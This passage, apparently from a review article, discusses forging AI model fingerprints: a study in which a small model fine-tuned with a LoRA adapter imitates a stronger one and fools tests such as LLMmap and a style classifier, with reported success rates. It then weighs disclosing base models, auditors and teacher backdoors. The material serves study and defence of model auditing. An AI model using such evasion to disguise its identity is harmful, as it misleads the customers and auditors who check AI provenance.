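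LLMmap was easy to fool when a model imitated another from its own family. When the two came from different families, LLMmap almost never accepted the imitation, but the writing-style classifier nearly always did. Model Equality Testing, which compares the statistics of two models' replies, was the hardest to fool overall. But it made errors even when there was no forgery, accepting the unaltered Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium 43.3% of the time.

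An investigator who uses several different tests would therefore catch many imitations, but fewer if the forger prepares for all of the tests. When the researchers trained the small Gemma model against all three tests, LLMmap accepted it as Gemma 7B 86% of the time and the style classifier did so 54.8% of the time.

A customer could also test what the model can do, since the forgery copied the stronger model's manner but not its ability. The imitation Gemma scored 38% on the MMLU knowledge test, while the genuine 7B model scored 58.7%. The study used no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so its success rates may not apply to the largest commercial models.

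The researchers also argue that a small adapter can't make an imitation perfect. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Suppose a layer in the strong model has rank 3,000, the matching layer in the weak one has rank 2,000, and the forger adds a LoRA correction of rank 16. The result has rank at most 2,016, so the two layers must give different outputs for some inputs. The proof covers a single layer and shows only that such inputs exist. An auditor with a limited number of queries may not find one that changes the model's reply.

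GhostPrint forges the identity of a model the forger controls. To frame another company this way, the forger would have to alter that company's model or serve an imitation under its name. Investigators can guard against an imitation by querying the company's official service and recording when and how they did so.

False attribution can happen without any intent to frame someone. In Kurian and colleagues' tests, LLMmap named the rewording model in 15% to 20% of trials. That model had produced the final wording, so the answer was partly right, but an investigator would have missed the model the provider was hiding.

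### Who should know the base model?

Fingerprinting matters most when a developer doesn't say what a student model was built from. A disclosure rule could let developers keep the base model's identity secret, or require them to reveal it either publicly or only to an auditor.

The reasons for concealing the teacher are partly commercial, since choosing a good one takes work. Secrecy also denies attackers an easy first step. But about 140 queries are usually enough to identify the teacher of an image classifier with frozen features, so secrecy gives little protection against anyone prepared to send them. It protects a heavily retrained student better, although that student may still have inherited its teacher's weaknesses.

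Secrecy also harms people other than the student's developer. If someone finds a backdoor in a popular teacher, customers of a service that hides its teacher can't tell whether they are affected. The teacher's owner also can't tell who is using the model against its terms. The student's developer may know which teacher was used but have a reason not to disclose it.

Public disclosure lets customers, researchers and the teacher's owner look up a model's teacher instead of relying on a fingerprint that may be wrong. It also makes an honest developer less likely to face a false accusation. To be useful in a recall, the disclosure should name the teacher's exact release and give its checksum. The main drawback is that attackers can also identify the teacher without sending a query, and when a flaw in the teacher becomes public, they have a list of targets. A developer can still lie, so somebody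 has to check at least some of the disclosures.

Disclosing the list only to an auditor would keep it from attackers while still allowing recalls. Chen and colleagues propose a third-party forensic service, and *FIT-Print* describes a trusted verifier that registers models and fingerprints with a date. The auditor could warn the owners of affected students privately. If it also had the students' weights, it could compare them directly with the base model's, so a host could not hide a model's origin by rewording or filtering its answers. The auditor would still need methods that work when the weights have been rearranged.

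This option depends on the auditor. A thief who copied the register would know the teacher of every student in it, and customers would have to trust findings they couldn't check. *FIT-Print* notes that no mature legal provisions exist for this kind of verifier. Zhang, Li and Wang argue that an audit's methods must be public for it to be credible, even though publishing them helps people who want to cheat. The auditor can publish the method and its error rates but keep the test queries secret until it has used them.

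The case for public disclosure is strongest for most student models built from popular public teachers, since an attacker can often find or guess the teacher anyway. Disclosure only to an auditor suits systems where a wrong label can let an unauthorized person through a door, at least until the owner has tested the student against attacks built on its teacher. Secrecy is easiest to defend when the choice of teacher has commercial value and few people depend on the product's safety. Even then, the developer should keep the exact teacher file and the training records, which it may need to respond to a recall or an accusation.
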